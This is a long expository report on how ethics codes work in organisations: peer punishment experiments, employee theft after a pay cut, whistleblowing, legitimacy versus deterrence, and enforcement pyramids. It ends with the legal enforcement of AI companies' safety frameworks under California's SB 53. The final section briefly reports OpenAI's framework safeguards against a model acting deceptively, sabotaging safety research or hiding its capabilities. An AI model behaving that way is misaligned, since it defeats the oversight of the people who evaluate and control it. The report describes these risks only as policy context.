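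The option to punish raised average contributions in Boston from 9.3 tokens to 18.0, but students in Athens gave an average of 6.4 tokens without it and 5.7 with it. Contributions rose by a statistically detectable amount in only 11 of the 16 cities, and they were lowest in the cities where participants punished cooperators most. People who expect punishment whether they give much or little have less reason to give more.

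In most cities, students who lost tokens to punishment in one round were more inclined to punish cooperators in the next, so revenge was probably one motive. Herrmann and colleagues suggest other motives, including resentment of people whose generosity makes others look bad. This resentment may be the most familiar motive at work. A cashier who insists on the second count every night makes her colleagues look careless and keeps them late, and they lose little by punishing her for it.

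Students punished cooperators more in countries where the rule of law is weak and where people more readily excuse tax evasion or fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal sanctions may work better alongside effective formal ones than in their place. The finding is a correlation across a small number of student groups, so it cannot establish that better courts, or a better disciplinary procedure in a company, would lead peers to punish free riders instead of cooperators.

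### Theft after a pay cut

Employees also have expectations of their employer. In an earlier review of experiments, Fehr and Gächter (1998) concluded that a large share of people will pay to reward kind acts and punish hostile ones, even anonymously. An employee who thinks the company has failed to meet its obligations can punish it by breaking the code.

*Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990) reports on a manufacturer of small mechanical parts in the American Midwest that had lost two large contracts. To avoid layoffs, the company cut wages by 15 percent for ten weeks at two of its plants. Greenberg chose at random which of the two would get a thorough explanation. At that plant, the company's president spent about 90 minutes with the staff, showing them charts of the cash flow, saying how much he regretted the cut, and answering questions for around an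 hour. At the other, a vice president announced the cut in about 15 minutes and took one or two questions. A third plant, which did not depend on the lost contracts, kept its normal pay.

Greenberg measured theft as the percentage of tools, supplies and other inventory that the company could not account for through sales, use, known waste or depreciation. The three plants did not differ significantly before the cut or after it ended. During the cut, the figure was 8.9 percent at the plant with the curt announcement, 5.7 percent at the plant with the full explanation and 3.7 percent at the plant with normal pay. Twelve of the 52 employees still working at the plant with the curt announcement (23 percent) resigned during those weeks, compared with 5 percent or less at the others.

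The full explanation did not restore anyone's wages, but employees who heard it did not rate their pay as less fair than before, whereas those who heard the curt announcement did. Greenberg could not tell whether the thieves wanted to make up for lost income or to hurt the company, because he did not know who had taken what, or whether the items were of any use to them.

The study covers 143 employees but only three plants, one for each treatment. Theft was measured as a single figure per plant per week, so the number of employees does little to make the comparison more reliable. The plants had similar theft figures before the pay cut, which makes a lasting difference in honesty between them unlikely, but the staff of one plant might have reacted worse to any pay cut, however well the company explained it. The two announcements also differed in length, content, tone and the rank of the speaker,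 so the study does not show which of these mattered.

Greenberg (1993), in *Stealing in the Name of Justice*, studied the question in a laboratory. According to 1cademy's *Greenberg's (1993) Study on Procedural Justice and Employee Theft*, students who got a curt explanation of their pay rate were more likely to take extra money than students who got an extensive one. This supports the general idea, although a student who takes extra money from a researcher has no continuing relationship to damage.

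Fair pay may matter less than the factory study suggests. In *Correlates of Employee Theft*, a survey of staff at 18 fast-food restaurants, employees' views on how fair procedures were and how deviant theft was helped to explain how much theft they had observed, but their views on how fair their pay was did not. The survey measured theft that employees had seen, so the results may partly reflect how closely they were watching.

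### Forbidden work in a French factory

Employees sometimes break a code together even when they have no quarrel with their employer. In the clearest case, French aerospace workers used company machines to make barbecue and car parts for themselves. Michel Anteby, who observed them, calls the practice poaching. Zelizer counts it among unauthorised collective enterprises, along with betting pools, factions and informal systems of trading jobs.

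According to Zelizer, such an enterprise weakens a code because its members break rules to keep it going, hide it from the organisation's monitoring, and discourage one another from reporting breaches to superiors. A worker in the French plant who informed on a colleague might have lost not only that colleague's friendship but also the cooperation of others, whom he needed to help or look away if he wanted a part for his own car. This fits the repeated-game condition well, because access to the group's help was worth more over the years than anything a single report was likely to bring.

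The managers who tolerated the practice relied on the same workers for the plant's official work. Zelizer notes that some unauthorised enterprises help an organisation by raising commitment or solving production problems. A supervisor who stopped the private work might therefore have lost cooperation he needed.

### Loyalty and reporting

The French workers had practical reasons to keep quiet, but people also hesitate to report someone close to them because it feels like a betrayal. In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) describe the choice as a conflict between fairness, which requires treating everyone the same, and loyalty, which requires treating one's own group better.

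In one of five online studies, 83 people rated how likely they would be to report seven offences, from stealing a dollar out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average was 5.32 if the offender was a stranger, 5.02 for an acquaintance, 4.48 for a close friend and 4.27 for a family member. People who valued fairness more than loyalty were more willing to report, with a correlation of 0.28.

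In two further studies, with 142 and 151 participants, people first wrote short essays on why fairness matters more than loyalty, or why loyalty matters more. Those who defended fairness were more willing to report wrongdoing, by 0.51 points in one study and 0.37 in the other. The essays had a clear effect when the offender was a friend or relative, but almost none when the offender was a stranger.

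Another 135 people recalled a real case in which they had known about someone's wrongdoing. Those who had reported it rated the influence of fairness on their decision at 8.0 out of 10 and the influence of loyalty at 4.7. Those who had kept quiet rated fairness at 4.5 and loyalty at 7.6. But people may describe past decisions in a flattering way, so some who kept quiet out of fear, or because reporting was too much trouble, may have cited loyalty instead.

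The fifth study came closest to real reporting. In it, 157 people wrote about either fairness or loyalty among online workers. They then saw careless work, supposedly by another worker, and rated whether he had broken the rules and whether the researchers should exclude him from future studies. The fairness group was harsher, at 4.36 against 3.72 on a 7-point scale. However, the other worker was an anonymous stranger who could not retaliate. The essays also reminded people of a value just before a decision, much as the Ten Commandments did in the experiment that 25 laboratories failed to replicate. The link between closeness and silence is therefore more convincing than the idea that an employer could encourage reporting with a writing exercise.

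Loyalty also seems to matter outside such exercises. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes a later survey by the same three researchers of 150 people from many professions, who thought they were filling in an ordinary workplace questionnaire. Concern for others and loyalty were the main factors connected with whistleblowing. Organisational factors appeared to matter much less than participants had expected.

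In a review of experiments, Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) note that people cooperate more when members of their group can report selfish behaviour, but that wrongdoers often disparage those who speak out. A team may therefore benefit from a member who is willing to report and still treat that person badly.

An employee can also be loyal to more than one group. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that a potential whistleblower has to weigh these loyalties against each other, and that drawing her attention to the wider group may help. A bookkeeper who thinks mainly of the three people in her office will probably protect the one who falsified an entry. If she thinks of everyone whose pension depends on the accounts, loyalty gives her a reason to report him. Keeping those people in mind is harder in practice, because she eats lunch with her colleagues and will never meet most of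 the pensioners.

### When reciprocity supports the code

Dungan, Waytz and Young (2014) discuss how loyalty and fairness might each deter or promote corruption. Much of reciprocity's effect depends on whom a breach harms. Zelizer's software developers protect their product's secrets because a leak would hurt all of them. If the same developers, just as honest and close as before, find a defect that will harm only customers, and disclosing it would delay everyone's bonus, their obligations to each other favour silence.

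Colleagues also have to see a breach before they can respond to it. Two cashiers who count their drawer together every night know at once when money is missing. A salesperson who misleads customers over the phone may damage the reputation of the whole office for years before anyone there finds out.

An employer can penalise a whole team for one member's breach, for example by cancelling everyone's bonus if anyone falsifies a record. This gives everyone a reason to stop a colleague who is about to falsify one. But once the record is false, the same rule gives the whole team, including those who would have objected, a reason to hide it. The employer can reduce that danger by letting the team keep its bonus if a member reports the false record before the employer discovers it.

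## How well the four routes work compared with formal penalties

An employer who penalises a whole team for one member's breach relies on both a formal penalty and the ties between colleagues. Most employers begin more simply, by writing an ethics code, handing it out and hoping people will follow it.

### A code on its own

In 1985 the philosopher John Ladd argued that ethics codes could not work, because the people who most need a code ignore it and good people already know what to do. He overlooked employees who would obey a rule if they knew what it required. For example, a buyer who doesn't know whether she may accept a $40 pen from a supplier can check the code.

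Kaptein and Schwartz (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, collected 79 studies of whether codes work. About 35 percent (about 28 studies) found that they do, 16 percent found a weak positive relationship, 33 percent (about 26 studies) found no significant relationship and 14 percent had mixed results. One study found that a code could be counterproductive.

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measured success. In 61 percent of the studies, they asked people for their impressions of conduct, mostly by questionnaire, and questionnaires generally gave more favourable results than other methods. Respondents were especially positive about their own companies' codes. In a 1980 survey, 91 percent of managers were satisfied with theirs. But a manager may be satisfied because the code makes the company look upright, whether or not anyone behaves differently.

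Only four studies used more or less objective data. In one of the most elaborate, Mathews compared the codes of 485 American manufacturers with the civil actions that four federal agencies took against them between 1973 and 1980. Codes made a slight difference that was not statistically significant. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because a company facing legal action has an extra reason to adopt a code. Kaptein and Schwartz add that a company with a code may also be an easier target for regulators.

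Researchers can avoid comparing unlike companies by following one company over time. After Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport introduced a code, damage to company vehicles fell by 25 percent within six months. But a fall at a single airport could have other causes, such as new drivers or better weather. Kaptein, who co-wrote the study that reported the fall, was also a director at KPMG Integrity, where he had helped more than 40 companies develop codes.

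Experiments are better at isolating the effect of a code, though the decisions in them are usually imaginary. In a 1982 experiment, Ford and colleagues described a boss who had made a large calculation error in a report that his own superior had already signed. The correct figures showed that a project would only break even. The boss asked the participant to sign the incorrect version and destroy the correct one. Some participants read that the company's code promised an amnesty to any employee who told the boss's superior the truth, while others read that the code had no rule for such a case. The two groups' decisions differed by only 3 percent. Ford and colleagues concluded that codes are not really effective. Kaptein and Schwartz object that the experiment only showed that the boss had more influence than the code.

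Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill ran a similar test on software developers in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers how they would act in a series of ethical dilemmas, and reminded some of them of the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for people who work in computing. They found no evidence that the code made a difference to their answers.

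These participants risked nothing by ignoring the code. In an earlier experiment with students, Laczniak and Inderrieden found signs that a code had an effect only if sanctions were attached to it. Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño reached a similar conclusion in *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010), a meta-analysis of more than 30 years of research on unethical decisions at work. Having a code had no detectable relationship with unethical choices, but people made fewer such choices where they thought the organisation enforced its code. Several factors also predicted actual behaviour better than they predicted intentions, so experiments that ask people only what they would do may underestimate some influences.

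### Legitimacy and shared values against expected punishment

The psychologist Tom Tyler and the management scholar Steven Blader compared two ways a company can enforce its rules. In the "command-and-control" approach, employees follow the rules because they expect the company to detect what they do and reward or punish it. In the "self-regulatory" approach, they follow the rules because they want to. Tyler and Blader expected this willingness to depend on whether employees believe that the company's authority is legitimate and that its moral values match their own.

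Command-and-control corresponds to sanctions in Zelizer's scheme, but the self-regulatory approach matches none of her routes exactly. Employees may share a company's values because the company selected people who already held them or because colleagues taught them. Tyler and Blader did not separate these possibilities or measure what colleagues owe each other.

Their first study, described in an article for NYU Stern, was a confidential survey of employees in one division of a multinational bank. The 540 respondents ranged from clerks to managers. On average they were 42 years old, earned $84,000 a year and had been with the bank for 13 years.

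The survey covered three kinds of conduct: compliance (how often employees followed their supervisor's policies), deference (how often they did so even when nobody would know) and rule-breaking (how often they neglected rules or instructions). Blader and Tyler measured expected detection by asking how much attention the supervisor paid to whether employees followed the rules, and the expected penalty by asking how much it would hurt to be caught. They also allowed for the possibility that a penalty matters only to someone who expects detection, as the deterrence condition implies.

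Among the bankers, legitimacy and shared values predicted all three kinds of conduct better than expected detection and punishment did. The employees reported their own conduct, however, and may have made it sound better than it was. Blader and Tyler therefore also asked supervisors to rate some of the employees in the second study. That study covered 4,430 employees of many American organisations and 831 supervisors, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Rule Adherence*, a summary of the research.

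In this larger sample, legitimacy and shared values were again related to all three kinds of conduct, and legitimacy seemed to matter somewhat more. The expected likelihood of detection was now also related to all three, and the expected penalty had a small effect on compliance and rule-breaking. Overall, legitimacy and shared values predicted deference and rule-breaking better than detection and punishment did. Detection and punishment were the better predictors of compliance, contrary to what Blader and Tyler had expected.

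That exception makes sense because deference is by definition what people do when nobody will know, so fear of detection can do little to encourage it. Most of what counts as compliance takes place where a supervisor can see it. Blader and Tyler repeated the analysis with the supervisors' ratings, and concluded from their research as a whole that command-and-control generally has the weaker influence. Using these ratings avoids the problem of employees flattering themselves, but supervisors cannot see how employees behave when alone and may give higher ratings to people they like.

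*Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings* (Tyler, 2005) cites an estimate from Tyler's earlier workplace research with Blader that incentives, meaning penalties and rewards, explain around 10 percent of the variance in behaviour between employees. A review of research on drug laws estimated that deterrence explains about 5 percent of drug use.

A single measure that explains 10 percent of the variance in behaviour has a correlation of about 0.32 with that behaviour. This is practically the same as the average correlation between integrity tests and job performance estimated by Sackett and colleagues, and employers find those tests useful enough to pay for. Tyler, however, describes such effects as limited.

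### Why these correlations do not show cause

Statistics on how much of the variation in conduct a penalty explains can make an effective penalty look useless. Suppose a bank always sends two people into the vault together and searches them both as they leave. Nobody steals from the vault, and every employee says that a thief would be caught. Because the answers don't vary, they can't explain differences in conduct, and a survey would show no effect from the searches. Yet if the bank stopped searching people, thefts might soon begin.

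Tyler (2014) writes in *Reducing corporate criminality* that nobody knows how much illegal behaviour there would be if companies believed they could commit fraud with no risk of punishment.

The relationship with legitimacy may be inflated for a different reason. One of the statements used to measure legitimacy was "Disobeying one's supervisor is seldom justified". An employee who agrees with this will probably also report that she follows her supervisor's policies, since the two questions measure nearly the same thing. Causation can also run the other way, because employees have a reason to think well of rules they have followed for 13 years, or to decide that management has no right to give orders if they break them. People whose values clash with the bank's may have left long before the survey, as Schneider's attrition model predicts.

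Reverse causation could also affect the results for detection. An employee who has broken rules for years without anyone noticing knows the risk is low. Her low estimate is a result of her conduct, although it may also encourage her to continue.

Repeating the survey elsewhere shows that the pattern is common, though it does not solve these problems. Tyler's book *Why People Cooperate* analyses answers from a national American sample, from New Yorkers interviewed by telephone and from several African countries. According to a review of the book in Metapsychology, social motives explained more of the variance than material incentives in every case.

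Field experiments give stronger evidence of cause. When a call centre varied its monitoring and restaurants installed software to detect theft, some employees changed their conduct. Legitimacy has less evidence of this kind. The closest is Greenberg's comparison of two ways to announce a pay cut, which used only one plant for each. An employer can therefore be fairly confident that monitoring affects conduct that leaves a record. The case for legitimacy also covers what people do unobserved, but the evidence of cause is weaker.

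Tyler and Blader's surveys do not support some of the advice that people draw from them. The Institute for Public Relations' summary recommends reducing or eliminating surveillance. It says that companies cannot use external pressure and also rely on employees' own wish to follow rules, because the pressure may undermine that wish. But Tyler and Blader did not reduce anyone's surveillance, and Tyler writes that companies nearly always have both norms and penalties, and that what matters is the balance between them.

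### Obedience to whom?

Legitimacy is most useful to an employer when its staff are hardest to supervise. Tyler, Callahan and Frost (2007), in *Armed, and Dangerous (?)*, made the same comparison among city police officers, federal law enforcement agents and American soldiers on active duty in Iraq, who often have to decide how to use force when no superior is present. In anonymous questionnaires, both legitimacy and agreement with the organisation's values were again related to following the rules.

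Legitimacy can also be dangerous. Tyler and colleagues note that military training uses it to overcome soldiers' moral inhibitions against killing. A soldier who accepts that his superiors are entitled to decide what is right may come to regard his own values as irrelevant.

The same can happen in an office. A clerk who believes that disobeying her supervisor is seldom justified will keep the company's rules as long as he does, but the same belief gives her a reason to comply when he asks her to backdate a contract. The boss in Ford's experiment, who wanted the correct figures destroyed, relied on this kind of obedience. Legitimacy therefore protects a code only if employees grant it to the rules or to someone above the boss, not just to the boss.

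Shared values are a better safeguard against a bad order, because a clerk who holds them has her own reason to refuse. They don't help when the values themselves are bad, as in an office where everyone thinks backdating harms nobody.

Tyler's 2005 article explicitly excludes companies whose leaders create an unethical climate for their own profit. It assumes that leaders want employees to follow the rules and are looking for the best way to get them to do so. That assumption did not hold at Brady's company.

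### Programmes based on values or on compliance

Companies apply these ideas through ethics programmes, which add training, advice, reporting lines and discipline to the code. A compliance-based programme focuses on preventing, detecting and punishing violations, while a values-based programme tries to get employees to commit to a set of values and ask for help when they are unsure how to apply them.

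Linda Treviño, Gary Weaver and two co-authors (1999) compared values-based and compliance-based ethics programmes in *Managing Ethics and Legal Compliance*, a survey of more than 10,000 employees at six large American companies. Results were best where employees saw the programme as values-based. These employees reported, for example, less unethical conduct around them and more willingness to raise concerns. Compliance-based programmes also helped, but less. Results were worst where employees thought the programme existed to protect top management from blame.

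The researchers measured how employees saw the programme, so a company cannot get these results just by calling its programme values-based. Employees form their view from how managers act. If a company dismisses a clerk for a false expense claim but lets a director with a much larger one resign "for personal reasons", employees may conclude that its talk of values is insincere. A penalty can also support a values-based programme if employees see it applied to someone senior.

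This survey has the same weakness as Tyler and Blader's. In a well-run company, people may behave better and think better of the ethics programme without either causing the other. The survey is large enough that the link between the two is unlikely to be due to chance, but it covers only six companies.

Kaptein and Schwartz report a 1994 finding by the Ethics Resource Center, an American research organisation, that also fits the idea that a code needs support. A code without other measures was associated with worse perceptions of conduct at work, while a code combined with ethics training and an ethics office was associated with better ones. The worse perceptions may arise because employees read an unsupported code as a sign of distrust, or as management's way of shifting blame if someone breaks the law.

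### Penalties when colleagues behave well or badly

Formal penalties should matter most where peer norms are bad, because more people there would otherwise break the rules. If 2 of 100 cashiers would steal at a strict branch and 30 of 100 at a lax one, a penalty that deterred all of them would stop 2 people at the strict branch and 30 at the lax one.

But bad peer norms also weaken the penalty. Suppose colleagues at the strict branch report 80 percent of the thefts they notice, and colleagues at the lax branch report 10 percent. If everything else is equal, a thief at the lax branch is only an eighth as likely to face punishment, so the penalty works worst at the branch that needs it most. An employer can get around this with detection that does not depend on colleagues, such as software that searches sales records, although no software can detect a lie that only a colleague heard.

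Falkenberg and Herremans, cited by Kaptein and Schwartz, found that pressures from the informal system, the unwritten expectations at work, were the dominant influence on ethical decisions. Tyler and colleagues expect formal and informal procedures usually to support each other, but they acknowledge that sociologists in one tradition expect work groups to develop their own norms that make rule-breaking easier. The French aerospace workers had such norms.

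### Penalties on companies and on the people in them

The penalties discussed so far are those that employers impose on employees. Governments also penalise companies, but the evidence on those penalties bears on a different question.

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) is a meta-analysis of 80 effect sizes from 58 studies of attempts to deter corporate crime. It covered laws, punitive sanctions, regulators' non-punitive measures such as inspection and education, and combinations of these. Combinations were the most likely to significantly reduce offending by individuals and companies. Consistent inspections with a cooperative or educational element also looked promising.

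CrimeSolutions, the US Department of Justice's guide to what works against crime, rates corporate deterrence as "Ineffective" for reducing corporate crime by individuals and companies. The rating covers laws, regulatory policies and punitive sanctions together, so the average effect can be close to zero even if some combinations work. Yeager (2016), in *The Elusive Deterrence of Corporate Crime*, stresses how little researchers know with confidence about how best to deter corporate crime.

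A weak average effect is roughly what the deterrence condition predicts, because enforcement is weak. Rorie, Simpson and colleagues (2018), in *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior*, note that authorities are unlikely to detect environmental offences by companies and that formal punishments tend to be mild. The research therefore provides little evidence of what would happen if punishment were likely and severe.

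To work, a penalty on a company also has to affect the person who makes the decision. Suppose a plant manager can save her company 1 million by not replacing its filters, and would earn a bonus of 50,000 for it. The company faces a 20 percent chance of a 10 million fine, an expected loss of 2 million, so it would be better off replacing the filters. But the shareholders pay the fine. If the company would dismiss the manager after a fine, at a cost to her of 200,000, her expected loss is 40,000, less than her bonus, so she leaves the old filters in place.

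A government fine ten times larger would change her calculation only if it led the company to scrap the bonus, check the filters or punish her more reliably. A study that finds no effect from fines on companies therefore does not show that employees ignore penalties, and evidence that penalties work well on cashiers does not show that fines would deter their employer.

Rorie and colleagues also list ways enforcement can affect companies without frightening them. An inspection reminds managers to check their equipment. When a competitor is penalised, companies that already obey the law are reassured that cheats do not get ahead. The fines in Asnières may have reassured punctual parents in the same way.

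Rorie and colleagues gave business professionals invented scenarios about environmental offences and about going further than the law requires, and asked what they would do. Fair procedures and the legitimacy of the law influenced their answers only when managers had direct contact with regulators. If the same holds inside companies, an ethics office cannot gain much legitimacy among employees who never deal with it.

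### Zelizer's ranking

Zelizer expected selection to be generally the easiest of the four routes for managers. New rewards and penalties would also be relatively easy, at least at first, while socialisation would be harder and changing the relations between colleagues would be hardest. She also expected the harder routes to transform an organisation more than the easier ones. Her two rankings do not match exactly, because she considers selection the easiest route but thinks that general rewards and punishments change an organisation least.

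Nobody has tested the rankings directly, but some of the evidence bears on them.

| Route | Expected cost | Expected change | Closest evidence on change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Lowest | Little | Integrity tests have a correlation of 0.15 with employers' records of misconduct |
| Sanctions | Low at first | Least | Monitoring software cut identifiable theft in restaurants by 22 percent |
| Socialisation | Higher | More | Police recruits with more complaint-prone classmates drew about 5 percent more complaints, and part of the effect lasted over a decade |
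| Reciprocity | Highest | Most | The option to punish group members raised final contributions from 3.2 to 18.2 tokens in Zurich but did not raise the average in Athens |

The figures cannot be used to rank the routes because they are in different units, such as complaints against police officers and tokens in a Zurich laboratory.

The restaurants are the clearest difficulty for Zelizer's view of sanctions. Their managers dismissed few people, yet theft fell and sales rose, which is a considerable change from an inexpensive measure. Zelizer could reply that the restaurants had not changed much, because the servers did the same jobs for the same managers and might have gone back to stealing if someone had switched the software off. The study did not test whether they would, and her paper does not define transformation precisely enough to tell whether this counts as one.

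She is right to qualify her claim that penalties are cheap with "at least initially". Tyler points out that employees have a reason to hide what they do, so the company has to keep paying for surveillance. Blader and Tyler add that employees often find ways around the surveillance, which leads companies to spend even more.

The harm done by selection is easy to underestimate, partly because some of it falls on the honest applicants who are rejected. Hiring the wrong person can also do a lot of harm if their misconduct spreads to colleagues.

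The evidence supports Zelizer's claim about how long the effects of socialisation last. It gives less support to the claim about their size, because classmates at the Chicago police academy had only a small influence on one another. Socialisation can also be inexpensive. The ethics questions in the financial advisers' exam may have reduced misconduct, and they cost employers little because regulators set the exam.

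Her claim about reciprocity has the least support. The experiments show that relations between group members can make a very large difference in either direction, but the researchers created those relations by changing the rules of a game. An employer cannot do this with people who have worked together for years. The French supervisors' reluctance to stop the private work makes Zelizer's view of the drawback plausible. To test the whole ranking, a company with many branches would have to divide them into groups at random, try a different route in each group, and follow them for several years.

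### Persuasion first, with penalties in reserve

Zelizer wrote that codes work, when they do, through some combination of the four routes. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a way to combine persuasion and penalties in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), a book about how governments should regulate companies.

In the enforcement pyramid, a regulator that finds a breach starts at the base by trying to persuade the company to comply. If that fails, it sends a warning letter. It can then escalate to a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspending the company's licence and finally revoking it. The pyramid is wide at the base because the regulator should be able to settle most cases there.

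The regulator starts with persuasion and escalates to penalties because it doesn't know at first why someone broke the rule. Some people misunderstood it or were careless, and punishing them at once wastes money and can turn them against the regulator. Others calculate that they will gain by breaking the rule, and will exploit a regulator that only uses persuasion. How people respond to persuasion shows the regulator which kind of person it is dealing with. Pettit's advice to save harsh sanctions for knaves has a similar logic.

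An employer can use the same approach. Suppose 100 cashiers skip the second count of the drawer. After a conversation about how the count protects them from suspicion, 70 start doing it. Another 20 start after a written warning, and the employer dismisses the remaining 10. With persuasion alone, 30 cashiers would still be skipping the count. If the employer had begun with dismissals, it would have lost 90 people who were willing to change.

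The 20 cashiers who respond to the warning do so because they believe something worse may follow. The warning stops working if they learn that the employer never dismisses anyone, as staff at many of the restaurants might have learned in time. Rorie and colleagues summarise Ayres and Braithwaite as arguing that cooperation has to be backed by the possibility of punishment. The day-care centres in Haifa had no heavier penalty to follow their small fine, whereas Asnières did.

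How the employer applies penalties also affects their legitimacy. In Tyler's research, the main source of legitimacy is procedural justice, the sense that authorities make decisions fairly. A cashier accused of theft will care whether she can tell her side of the story, whether the supervisor checks the records, whether he would treat a favourite the same way, whether he is polite to her, and whether she can appeal. An employer that meets these conditions can punish her without losing her colleagues' respect, and might even gain some.

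Overall, the evidence favours combining the routes over replacing penalties with values. Codes seem to do little without enforcement, and combined measures have the best record against corporate crime. However, most of the research on combinations does not show which measures were effective.

The pyramid is least suitable for a breach that does great harm the first time. An employee who plans a single large fraud has little to fear if she expects only a conversation after a first offence. Ayres and Braithwaite treat starting at the base of the pyramid as a presumption that a regulator can set aside, so an employer could dismiss someone for a first offence of this kind. The employer would have to announce this in advance and would still need to detect the fraud.

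The pyramid also works only if someone is willing to move from warnings to heavier penalties. Braithwaite designed it for a regulator outside the company. Inside a company, the people who decide whether a warning becomes a dismissal may have broken the rule themselves, as at Brady's company, or profited when someone else did.

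## Penalties for AI companies that break their stated safety commitments

When an AI company breaks a safety commitment, the executives responsible for punishing the breach may have ordered it themselves. A government can punish the company instead, but only if a law makes the commitment binding. California's SB 53, the first American law written for this purpose, took effect in January 2026.

### Who decides whether a company has kept its word

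AI companies make their most detailed promises in safety frameworks, which set risk thresholds for their models and the safeguards each threshold requires. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with such a framework in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* to rate how dangerous a model could be in fields such as cybersecurity. The company promises not to deploy a model rated "High" until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a model rated "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The board can reverse that decision.

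Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 let staff report possible breaches anonymously to a Responsible Scaling Officer. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a larger role to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. The trust can now request an external review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of changes.

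At Google DeepMind, a Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026). The company added a governance section to its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

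At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, insiders decide whether a model is safe enough to release under the company's own rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised corrective action when they confirm a breach, but have not said what it would be. By contrast, Google's 2004 code for employees listed dismissal as a possible penalty.

Anthropic has admitted some minor breaches. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies, quotes Anthropic as reporting that it finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Outsiders know of these breaches because the company chose to disclose them.

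In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt compared AI development with medicine. Doctors have a legal duty to put their patients' interests first, and professional bodies can sanction those who don't. AI developers had no equivalent duty, and no such body could sanction them. Mittelstadt thought reputational risk was a poor substitute because it matters only while the public is paying attention. He also pointed out that companies' declarations give governments a reason not to regulate, which is a display effect, as the term is used for ethics codes.

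### How a promise becomes a legal duty

SB 53 makes a company's own framework binding. It covers developers of AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must write, publish and follow a framework, and review it at least once a year, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The company largely decides how strict its framework is, and the state can penalise it for not following the framework.

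Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it does not follow its framework, fails to publish a required document, does not report certain incidents or makes a prohibited false statement. Only the attorney general can sue. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

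Laws against deceptive business practices can also make a promise enforceable, even though legislators did not write them for AI. If a company announces that trained staff watch every dangerous test and nobody does, it has misled the public, even though no law required it to watch the tests. The duty is only to be truthful, so a company can avoid liability by promising less, or by promising something too vague to be proved false. A prosecutor would struggle to prove, for example, that OpenAI had not "sufficiently minimized" a risk.

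The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the national ban on deceptive practices. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception under that ban, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek fines if it disobeys the order. States have their own versions of the ban, and several allow fines for a first violation.

European law depends less on what a company promises. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, whether or not they have published any commitments. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce the risks their models pose.

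| Law | What it penalises | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Not following one's own framework, and related breaches | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | Breaches of duties modelled largely on SB 53 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| AI Act, European Union | Breaches by providers of general-purpose AI models | 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
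| Unfair Competition Law, California | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | $2,500 per violation |
| Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, Florida | Deceptive and unfair business practices | $10,000 per violation |

The European maximum rises with company size once turnover passes €500 million, the point at which 3% of turnover exceeds €15 million. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. The California and New York maximums are the same for every company they cover, though a court can add up the penalties for several violations. Section 22757.15 does not specify how to count violations. If a company releases a model without a required safeguard and leaves it on the market for 50 days, a court might find one violation or 50.

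### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute over SB 53 arose within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore the law.

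Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards meant to stop a model with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level of risk and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before releasing it.

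OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. In the safety report published with the model, the company wrote that the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked this ability, so it saw no need for the safeguards. It also admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said the safety report was meant to clarify it.

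OpenAI's defence therefore depends on the claims that the framework requires the safeguards only for models with both high cyber risk and long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacks that autonomy. If either claim is wrong, the company should have applied the safeguards.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, rejected the first claim, saying he had read the documents and did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project also disputed the second, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI answered that its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no long-range autonomy, but also said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests.

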